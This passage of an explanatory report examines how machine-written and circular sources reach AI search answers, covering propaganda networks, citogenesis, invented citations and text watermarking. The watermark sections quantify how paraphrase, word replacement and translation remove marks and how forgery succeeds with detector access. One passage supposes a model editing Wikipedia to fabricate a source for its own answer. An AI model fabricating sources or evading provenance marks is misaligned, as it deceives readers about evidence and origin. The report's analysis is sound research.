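The two sets of results are closer than they look. In NewsGuard's test, only 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to the network's articles. The same claims also circulated elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeated one hadn't necessarily got it from the network. NewsGuard's questions were also harder, since some imitated a user trying to produce propaganda. Both tests suggest the network's material can get into answers, but neither shows that it has changed models' general answers about Russia or Ukraine.

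Later that year, NewsGuard also found that the chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The results were more encouraging in July 2026, when NewsGuard and NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. NPR reports that the chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search, which counted as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story.

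AI summaries in search engines did worse than both chatbots and ordinary search. Google's summaries usually debunked the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

Sources still seemed to matter in this test, since Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story. In another case, Meta AI said that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The magazine had never published such a story. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

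The test covered stories that NewsGuard had already investigated. If its fact-checks or similar reports were online at the time, the chatbots had reliable sources to find. They would probably do worse on a new false story that nobody had examined yet.

The Pravda network is hard to classify as machine-written or human-written. Software copies and translates most of its articles, so a machine may have chosen the words on a page, but the claims come from state media and Telegram posts. NPR says propagandists have used generative AI to increase the output of at least one pro-Kremlin site, which it doesn't name. An AI-text detector might flag some of these pages and miss others, but neither result would show a reader that the story came from the Russian government.

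### When a model writes its own source

In the Fudan experiment, ChatGPT sometimes cited articles it had drafted itself. The researchers chose the topic, an invented concept, then edited ChatGPT's drafts and posted them online. Once ChatGPT had found the articles, it cited them in 7 of its next 20 answers. Two of the 20 also repeated a marker from the text. A reader who opened one of those links to check ChatGPT's answer would have found text that ChatGPT had drafted.

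The 2021 WebGPT paper warned that a model able to fill in online forms, which WebGPT could not do, could edit Wikipedia on its own to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Nobody would have to teach it to do this, because if a model happened to try this and raters preferred the resulting answer, further training would probably reinforce the behavior. AI agents have posted to real websites during evaluations in 2026, but none is known to have created a source and then cited it.

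## When does a machine-written source count as evidence?

The articles that ChatGPT drafted about an invented concept were not evidence for ChatGPT's answers. But most machine-written pages are about real things, and many are accurate, so machine authorship alone doesn't rule out a page as evidence. A machine-written page can be good evidence if someone has checked it against facts from outside the model. It is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed a mistake, and it adds no evidence if it merely repeats the answer the reader is checking.

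### The case for ignoring authorship

A claim about iron tablets is true or false whether a person or a machine wrote it. Content-farm writers often know little about their subjects too, and they copied each other long before language models existed. Axios quotes the view that AI-generated content is in many cases as good as human writing, or better. When Yu and colleagues filled a search pool with helpful machine-written pages, the accuracy of the answers barely changed. Rejecting every machine-written page would discard a lot of good information, and would require a detector that never flags human writing by mistake.

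For some claims, this settles the matter. A reader who can follow a calculation doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it down.

Readers can't check most of what they look up for themselves. A reader can't measure how nelvaprin and iron interact, for example, so saying that authorship doesn't matter if the text is accurate assumes what the reader was trying to find out. It is more useful to ask whether the page would look different if the claim were false. The answer depends on how the claim got onto the page, and a reader can't tell that from the text alone, because a hospital's page and an invented clinic's page can contain the same sentence.

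### Who checked the page

Suppose the hospital had a language model draft its page too. The model writes that patients should leave four hours between nelvaprin and iron, and the pharmacist checks the figure against the trial data before the hospital publishes it. The page is machine-written, but most of its value as evidence comes from the pharmacist's check. If the model had written "two hours", the pharmacist would probably have corrected it. The hospital also has a reason to get the page right, because patients can complain or sue. If a reader reports a mistake, someone there can fix it.

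Nobody checked the model's text before it was published on the invented clinic's site. If the model had written "two hours", the page would show that figure under the same reviewer's photograph.

Accountability matters because it makes false statements less likely to appear on a page and less likely to stay there. Neither human authorship nor a publisher's name guarantees accountability. Newspapers publish machine-written text without saying so, and readers can't tell how closely an editor read it.

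### How much a page should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this more precise. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 1. A certain kind of page contains the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Finding one such page multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two numbers:

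odds after = odds before × (0.9 / 0.2) = 1 × 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 are a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%. Three such pages multiply the odds by 4.5 three times, giving about 91 to 1, or 99%. But this works only if the pages are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make the same mistake on another more likely. If the second and third pages are copies of the first, they contain the claim whenever the first does, so the reader should stay at 82%. The same applies to articles that one GEO vendor has placed on different sites.

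Partial copying falls in between. Suppose the author of a second page copies the first half the time and otherwise works independently. Once the reader has found the claim on the first page, the chance of finding it on the second is:

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the claim is true
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the claim is false

The second page therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6.

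| What the reader finds | Odds multiplied by | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 4.5 | 82% |
| Two independent pages | 20 | 95% |
| Two pages, where the second copies the first half the time | 7.1 | 88% |
| Three independent pages | 91 | 99% |
| Three copies of one page | 4.5 | 82% |
| A page that repeats the model's own answer, true or not | 1 | 50% |

The last row covers a case where someone posts a chatbot's answer online and the chatbot later cites the post. The post contains the claim because the chatbot produced it, and the chatbot would have produced it even if it were false. The post therefore adds no evidence for a reader who already has the chatbot's answer. It may still be useful to someone who has never seen the answer, since chatbots are often right.

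The same formula can account for checking. If the pharmacist catches three-quarters of the false figures and accepts all the true ones, the 0.2 falls to 0.05, and a single page raises belief to 95%. One checked page is then about as strong evidence as two independent unchecked ones.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody can look up the real ones for a given page, but they show how much miscounting sources can distort a reader's confidence. A reader who mistakes three copies for three independent pages will have 1% doubt when it should be 18%.

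### Different models make the same mistakes

Pages written by different models aren't fully independent evidence, because models' mistakes overlap a lot. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

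Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company, size and design. This suggests that shared mistakes won't become less common as models improve. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

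Shared mistakes also affect people who use one chatbot to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

Random guessing is a low bar, since some wrong answers are tempting to people as well. A comparison with people is more telling. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the typical range is 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts helps about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

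n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

A majority vote among models can still give the wrong answer because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

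These studies tested models on set questions, not on web pages. Models that write pages from good sources may well share fewer mistakes. But a content farm that uses a model to generate several thousand articles without giving it any sources probably publishes much the same mistakes as its competitors.

### When a model reads its own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when a model's answers go online and come back as sources. Both work at Graphite, the marketing agency that also counted machine-written articles. They began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for questions such as who the best streamers are on the live video site Twitch. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from those pages. The researchers then had the model expand one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the original pages with that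 article, and started the next round.

At first, the ten answers about Twitch named different sets of streamers. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc had gone from half the answers to all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned, had disappeared. When the researchers ran the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time. The streamers the model ended up naming therefore depended largely on chance, but someone who asked the question repeatedly would have seen the same ones every time.

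The researchers called a question like this collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. For questions that don't call for a list, such as how to improve one's personal branding, every sampled pair of answers had to be paraphrases of each other. Collapse occurred in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, and with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a more realistic version, where the new articles joined a searchable pool and competed with the original pages, 74–83% of simulations still collapsed, depending on the model version and type of question. There was no collapse without articles based on the model's own answers.

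The model cited articles based on its own answers far more often than other machine-written pages. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, the company's own version of the study, reports that just after the first new article was added, the article based on the model's own answer had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other machine-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. Part of the reason is that an article expanded from an answer fits the question unusually well. But even among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the rates were 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for the original pages. Graphite couldn't tell whether the model preferred the content or the style of its own articles, and didn't test whether models also favour each other's.

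This is bad for readers because the pages that add nothing to the model's answer are the ones it is most likely to cite. How often this happens outside a simulation is unknown. Druck and Smith's simulation added no new human-written pages, while people keep publishing on the real web. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that the study doesn't prove that AI search is already collapsing, and that Graphite has a commercial stake in the subject.

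Axios also points out that convergence is fine for factual questions, since everyone who asks who won the 2024 Super Bowl should get the same answer. That is true as long as the answer is right. If it is wrong, and articles based on it have crowded out the original pages, no accurate source is left to correct it.

### Wikipedia errors that came back as sources

People have been creating loops like this for a long time. In a 2011 comic, Randall Munroe called the Wikipedia version "citogenesis". Someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor cites the journalist's article as the source.

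In July 2008, a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He gave no source and assumed that someone would notice. According to Wikipedia's *Brazilian aardvark*, the phrase had never appeared online before. About a year later, he found it on hundreds of websites. It later appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, and works published by the universities of Chicago and Cambridge. Anyone who checked the nickname against those publications would have found what looked like excellent support. Wikipedia's editors removed it after the *New Yorker* told the story in May 2014.

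A loop can also make a mistake hard to remove. In 2009, someone wrote on Wikipedia that the Casio F-91W watch came out in 1991, and a BBC article repeated this in 2011. Primary sources confirmed that the watch came out in 1989, but editors had trouble correcting the page because the BBC is normally a reliable source. They restored the right year only after a US television station reported on the mix-up in 2019, which gave them a source to cite.

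### Invented papers with real citation counts

Scholarly indexes can turn an invented reference into an apparently real paper. Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, received a manuscript that cited an article of his called "Education governance and datafication". He had never written it. When he searched for the title, as *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) recounts, he found it elsewhere with a different journal and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how such a reference gains credibility:

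1. A person or a model makes up a reference, or garbles a real one, and it ends up in a published paper.
2. Google Scholar reads the paper's reference list and looks for the cited work. If it can't find the work, it may create a stub, an entry with a title but no document behind it.
3. The stub collects a citation count. The one for Williamson's supposed article reached 43.
4. Other authors mistake the stub for a real paper and cite it, which raises the count further.
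5. Someone asks a chatbot whether the paper exists, and it finds one of the papers that cite it. The free version of ChatGPT told Tay that the article was real and pointed to another journal's page, which had merely cited it.

A paid version of ChatGPT sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors. Tay also notes that two other indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, don't seem to create stubs for works they can't find. Research tools that search only those indexes therefore avoid much of the problem.

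A model may not have started this loop. Some of the papers citing the article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, although their journals are so poor that the dates may be wrong. People have done the same thing without AI. The publisher Elsevier once made up a reference to illustrate its formatting rules, and by 2019 the made-up reference had more than 500 citations, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019).

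Language models have made the first step much more common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references were untraceable even before ChatGPT, mostly because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimate that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Journals catch few of them. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

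The researchers also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist but that several papers already cite. These entries make invented references harder to count, because the researchers counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. Williamson's supposed article, with its 43 citations, would probably have counted as real.

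Even specialists can find invented work cited under their names. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how Guillaume Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

### Chatbots that cite an AI-written encyclopedia

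In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite it. Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics* summarises tests by the *Guardian*, which found nine Grokipedia citations in GPT-5.2's answers to more than a dozen questions. The citations were mainly on obscure or sensitive subjects, such as pay in Iran's Basij militia. ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia on widely covered controversies such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Grokipedia material has also appeared in Claude's answers, according to heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*.

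Grokipedia is still a minor source for ChatGPT. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes figures that Ahrefs gave *The Verge*. Across 13.6 million prompts, Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses (about 2%), while English-language Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million (about 21%).

ChatGPT can end up citing an article written by xAI's model when the subject is a data void, meaning that few other pages cover it. A user who asks about the subject and opens the cited link finds an encyclopedia entry that agrees with the answer. The sourcing isn't circular, because one company's model wrote the entry and another's cited it. It would become circular if someone published ChatGPT's answer and xAI's model used that page to update the entry.

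Even without a closed loop, the Grokipedia entry is weaker evidence than it looks. It has a well-known publisher, but no human editor wrote it, and models from different companies share many mistakes. Finding the same statement in Wikipedia may not confirm it, since *The Verge* describes Grokipedia as a Wikipedia clone and the two entries may have a single origin.

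## Do watermarks in machine-written text survive editing?

Most machine-written pages don't disclose that AI wrote them, but a growing number contain a watermark, a statistical pattern that a company puts into text as its model generates it. A detector with the right key can find the pattern. Watermarks often survive light editing in long passages, but a single paraphrase removes most of them. Ordinary readers can't run the detectors, and many models don't watermark their text.

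### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used this freedom to hide a pattern. Their method adds a few steps each time the model is about to choose a token:

1. A secret key and the previous token go into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
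2. The output splits the model's vocabulary into a green list, with a fixed share g of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a bonus to the scores of the green tokens, which makes them more likely.
4. The model picks a token, and the process starts again with a new split.

With g = 0.25 and a bonus of 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If every token were equally likely, the chance of a green one would rise from 25% to 71%. But if a red token had a probability of 99.9%, the chance of a green one would rise only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore mostly affects places where several words would fit, and it rarely changes a name or a number.

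Someone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens. In a text of T tokens, chance alone should produce about gT of them. If the count is G, the test is:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The result is how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. With a threshold of 4, the detector should wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000.

Suppose a watermarked text has 200 tokens, of which 100 are green. Chance would give 50, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is 8.2 and the detector easily finds the watermark. If someone paraphrases the text and leaves 65 green tokens, z falls to 2.4 and the detector misses it. Some of the pattern remains, though. An 800-token text with the same share of green tokens as the paraphrase would have 260, where chance would give 200, so z would be 4.9 and the detector would catch it.

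Rearranging the formula gives the length a text needs to reach the threshold, again with g = 0.25:

| Green share after editing | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48 |
| 40% | 133 |
| 32.5% | 533 |
| 30% | 1,200 |
| 27.5% | 4,800 |

A lower threshold would help with short texts. At 2.3, the detector would catch the 200-token paraphrase, but it would also flag about one unmarked text in 100.

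The formula assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true of repetitive text. If a phrase that happens to be green appears 20 times in a page's menus and footers, it counts 20 times. InfoQ (2026) reports concerns about false positives on boilerplate code and configuration files, where the wording varies little.

### How SynthID-Text differs

The green-list method makes some words more likely than the probabilities the model assigned them. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this on average by holding a small tournament between candidate words that the model has drawn at random. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

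Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. Suppose the model gives each a 50% chance and draws two candidates, which may be the same word. The key and the preceding words assign each word a value of 0 or 1. The model uses the candidate with the higher value, or picks one at random if they tie. If "overcast" has the higher value, the model uses it unless both draws were "grey", so its chance rises to 75%.

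| Values of "overcast" and "grey" | Chance of "overcast" | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0 and 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Average of the four | 50% | 0.625 |

Averaged over many contexts, "overcast" still appears half the time, matching the probability the model gave it. But the winners' values average 0.625, while the values of words chosen without the key would average 0.5. The detector recalculates the values and checks for this excess, which requires the key but not the model. The real method strengthens the signal by using more candidates and many rounds. When only one word will do, every candidate is the same and the tournament adds no signal.

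SynthID-Text also skips the tournament when the same few preceding words come up again, which reduces the problem with repetition.

Google tested the method in a live trial that gave some Gemini users watermarked answers. Ratings of nearly 20 million responses showed no significant difference in thumbs up or thumbs down between watermarked and unmarked answers. People who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make the text worse, but the live trial didn't test whether the watermark survives editing.

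### What different kinds of editing do

Replacing a word also disrupts the watermark in the next few words, because the pattern at each position depends on both the key and the preceding tokens. Suppose each word is one token and a method looks back at four tokens. A position then keeps its original pattern only if its own word and the four before it are unchanged. If someone replaces 10% of the words at random, about 59% of positions (0.9⁵) keep their pattern. If they replace 25%, about 24% do. For a method that looks back at one token, the figures are 81% and 56%.

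Replacing words with synonyms can make OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, much harder to detect. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, gives the company's figures for passages of 400 tokens, or about 300 English words. The detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited passages, in 66% of passages with 10% of their words replaced, and in 17% of those with 25% replaced.

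Researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland got better results for light editing. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) marked answers averaging 360 tokens with four watermark designs. After they replaced 10% of the words, the detectors missed between 1.5% and 34% of the texts, depending on the design. The detector for Meta's own TextSeal missed about 7%, and 27% when they replaced 20% of the words. They used a stricter false-positive rate than OpenAI (0.1% against 1%).

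The two sets of figures come from different models and texts, so they don't show that TextSeal is better. Milis and colleagues used a small model on open-ended questions and left its word choice fairly random, which gives a watermark many word choices to influence. OpenAI's models may leave fewer.

Paraphrasing did far more damage. When Milis and colleagues had a language model rephrase the marked answers, the detectors missed 70% to 95% of them. The rephrasing model was smaller than the one that wrote the answers, and it had no access to the detector. Anyone who runs articles through a second model to make them look original may therefore remove the watermark unintentionally.

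Translation replaces every word, so it probably removes most of the original watermark. OpenAI lists it among the changes that can cause a detector to miss a watermark. However, if Claude does the translating, the translation carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word. Some newer designs tie the watermark to the meaning of the text to help it survive rewording. Results for these designs need careful reading, because a detection threshold set on English text may produce a different rate of false positives in another language. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) gives this warning about its own tests in German and French.

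Mixing marked and human text weakens the watermark signal even when the marked words are unchanged. In the green-list example, the 200-token passage has 50 more green tokens than chance would produce. If the passage is part of an 800-token article that is otherwise human-written, z falls from 8.2 to 4.1, just above the threshold. In a 1,000-token article, z is 3.7 and the detector misses the passage. Testing each passage separately would help, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

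Some text is hard to watermark even before anyone edits it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that textGrain's detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology but only about 80% of 200-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where there is less choice of words. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% on 256-token passages, with a 0.1% false-positive target. Mistral found that its method outperformed both SynthID-Text and textGrain, while OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text. Each company ran its own comparison, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which method is best.

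### Watermarks on human writing

A page can also carry a watermark when its content came from a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up, translate or format a press release could end up with a watermarked document. This is certainly true of translations. Proofreading is less of a problem because Claude changes only a few words, often too few for the watermark to be detected. According to Anthropic, a watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

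People can also abuse a genuine watermark. If someone takes a watermarked article on nelvaprin and changes "four hours" to "two hours", nearly all of the watermark survives. The detector will correctly report that a company's model was involved, so a reader may blame the model for the false figure.

Adding a watermark to text that a model never touched is harder, at least while the detector is secret. Milis and colleagues tried this and removal with three levels of access to a detector. The ranges cover four watermark designs, two of them green-list methods:

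| Successful attacks | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector that scores each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by paraphrase | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by paraphrase | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56% |

Companies usually keep their detectors private because they fear such attacks. The results in the table are a good reason not to publish token-by-token scores, but a much weaker reason to withhold yes-or-no answers. Paraphrasing already removes most watermarks without access to a detector, and a yes-or-no answer hardly helps a forger.

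Secrecy doesn't rule out forgery, because an attacker can collect many marked texts and learn the pattern from them. In tests by Milis and colleagues, this worked on most human texts when the watermark depended on the previous two tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on the previous three. Using more previous tokens makes a watermark harder to forge but easier to damage by editing.

Milis and colleagues propose using two keys, each for about half of the tokens. The company would publish a detector for one key and keep the other secret. A forger with the public detector would strengthen only the public half, and the company could notice the imbalance. This check caught most forgeries, but when attackers knew about it and limited their changes, their best attack still got past both tests on 45% of texts.

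A cryptographic signature hidden in the wording could prevent forgery altogether while letting anyone check it. But according to Milis and colleagues, no such design is yet both fast and robust to editing.

### Is a watermark that nobody can remove possible?

In 2023, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can withstand every attacker, given two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality and could, over many steps, turn the text into any other good answer to the same prompt.

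An attacker who keeps only edits that don't make the text worse will gradually move away from the original. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A detector that still flags it must also flag many good answers that never had a watermark, so any useful detector will miss it. Keeping the detector secret doesn't help, because the attacker never needs to use it.

One reply is that the assumptions may fail, since judging a long technical document takes expertise and a small change to a proof can ruin it. There are also proofs that some watermarks can't be removed without harming the text, but they have to assume that the attacker knows too little about good writing to do without the marked model. Otherwise, the attacker could train another model. That assumption looks weak for ordinary web articles, since anyone can download a model that writes them well. A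 content farm owner who publishes articles unread doesn't need to preserve their quality at all.

Another reply is that the theorem concerns determined attackers. Most people who publish machine-written text have little reason to remove a pattern that their readers can't detect, so even a fragile watermark could identify much of that text. This seems right for now, but publishers would have a reason to remove the watermark if search engines began to demote marked pages.

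Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but suggests the result is then arguably no longer AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person rewrote the text, but if another model did, the page is still machine-written and probably repeats the first model's errors.

### Who marks text and who can check it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all watermark some of their models' text, partly because EU rules now require machine-readable marks. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models, all of which have text watermarks wherever Anthropic offers them. The method is a version of SynthID-Text. Some older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings.

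OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on 5 October 2026. It said that within weeks it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default in the EU, but not elsewhere. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini. Mistral published its method only on 2 December.

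Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the largest gap. All of these watermarks change how the software picks words, and someone who runs a model on their own computer controls that software. Researchers have trained watermarks into a model's weights instead, but developers would have to choose to do this. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reviewed public documentation in September and found no claim of a watermark for the DeepSeek, GLM, Llama and Qwen models used in its experiments. These were older models, and they could have undocumented watermarks.

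Readers can't run the main detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, and its tool reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. In 2025, Google's tools also gave only yes-or-no results, with no confidence level, according to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025).

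Each detector finds only its own company's watermark, so a thorough check would need several. If someone ran five detectors that each had a 1% false-positive rate, about 5% of unmarked pages would trigger at least one. One requirement for marking text, according to a study for the European Commission (2026), is a single method that works across companies, but no such method is in general use.

Without the key, even a specialist struggles to confirm that a model watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, repeatedly asked Claude to write different strings of digits and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the digits. An established version of this test found no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

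A redesigned test found a strong dependence in Fable and almost none in two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some strings than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also showed a dependence of about the same size. After Anthropic marked the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar pattern, so a watermark is now the more likely explanation. However, the final test took thousands of requests to the model, and a reader with a single web page can't run a comparable test.

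### A watermark on a cited page

Suppose a fact-checker runs one company's watermark detector on a page that an AI search system has cited. The audit of four systems roughly estimated that 20% of cited pages are machine-written. Suppose also that 30% of those machine-written pages come from this company's watermarked models, and that the detector still catches two-thirds of the watermarked pages after editing but flags 1% of pages without the watermark.

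If the detector finds a watermark, the chance that the page is machine-written rises from 20% to about 84%. If it finds none, the chance falls only to 17%, because most machine-written pages never had this watermark. A detector that caught as many machine-written pages with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise the chance to 98% when it found a watermark. A negative result from an ordinary AI-text detector is more reassuring, because such a detector looks for signs of any model. Many machine-written pages went online before Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text, and nobody can add a watermark to them now.

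Watermarks may be more useful to the companies that run AI search systems. OpenAI could run its own watermark detector on the pages ChatGPT retrieves and learn that ChatGPT was about to cite text written by an OpenAI model. A detector that can only tell human from machine writing couldn't show this. The check would help OpenAI judge whether a source is independent of ChatGPT, which readers can hardly do for themselves. However, it would usually miss a paraphrased copy of ChatGPT's answer.

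A watermark doesn't show whether a page is true, so a reader who treats one as a warning could trust the wrong page. The hospital's page on nelvaprin may carry a watermark if Claude drafted it, even though a pharmacist checked the content. The invented clinic's article may have none because its owner used an open-weight model or had the text paraphrased.

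## Can signed provenance records such as C2PA vouch for a cited page?

A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file or page, about who made or changed it and with what tools. A watermark shows at most that a model was involved, but a provenance record can also identify the hospital that published a page on nelvaprin. A valid record proves who or what signed the content and that the signed parts haven't changed since, but not that the content is true or that a person wrote it. The technology is most developed for photographs. On web pages, ordinary publishing software can break a record, and few publishers seem to use records for text.

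### How C2PA builds a record

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Users see its records as Content Credentials. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) describes how a camera or program builds one:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model or the edits someone made.
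2. It calculates a hash of the content and adds it as another assertion. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any part of the input changes.
3. It lists all the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
5. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key.

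According to C2PA's implementation guidance, one assertion in the record must state whether the program created the file or opened an existing one. If a generative model created the content, the record must give that as the source type.

A program called a validator checks the record by recalculating the hashes and testing the signature. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the chance that an altered file has the same hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The validator also checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on a trust list, usually the one C2PA maintains. If the owner of a content farm signed pages with a certificate they had issued themselves, the signatures would be mathematically correct, but the validator wouldn't report the signer as trusted.

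A C2PA signature often identifies a product rather than a publisher. Since version 2.0 (January 2024), C2PA's trust list has been for certificates issued to hardware and software. According to C2PA's explainer for version 2.4, the core specification doesn't directly address the identity of people or organisations, although extensions let them add it. Without an extension, a reader who wants to know which hospital published a page may learn only which program signed it.

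### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street for a newspaper, and the camera signs the image as it saves the file. The signed record contains details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash of the image. For still images only, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can also confirm that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen.

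The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program. The crop changes the image, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The program therefore checks the camera's record before the edit and saves the result of that check. It keeps the old record as the history of an "ingredient" and adds a new one that lists the crop, contains a hash of the cropped image and has the program's signature. When an editor at the newspaper brightens the picture, their software does the same. Finally, the newspaper's publishing system adds a record of publication.

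The reader's validator can compare only the newest hash with the image, because the file doesn't contain the earlier versions. For earlier steps, the reader relies on the checks each program recorded at the time.

The newspaper can redact some information, such as the photographer's location, but the new record must show that something is missing. Nobody may redact the list of edits or the hash.

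| What someone does to the published photograph | What a validator finds |
|---|---|
| Changes part of the image | The image doesn't match its hash |
| Changes the camera model in an assertion | The assertion doesn't match its hash in the claim |
| Changes the claim to hide either of these | The signature fails |
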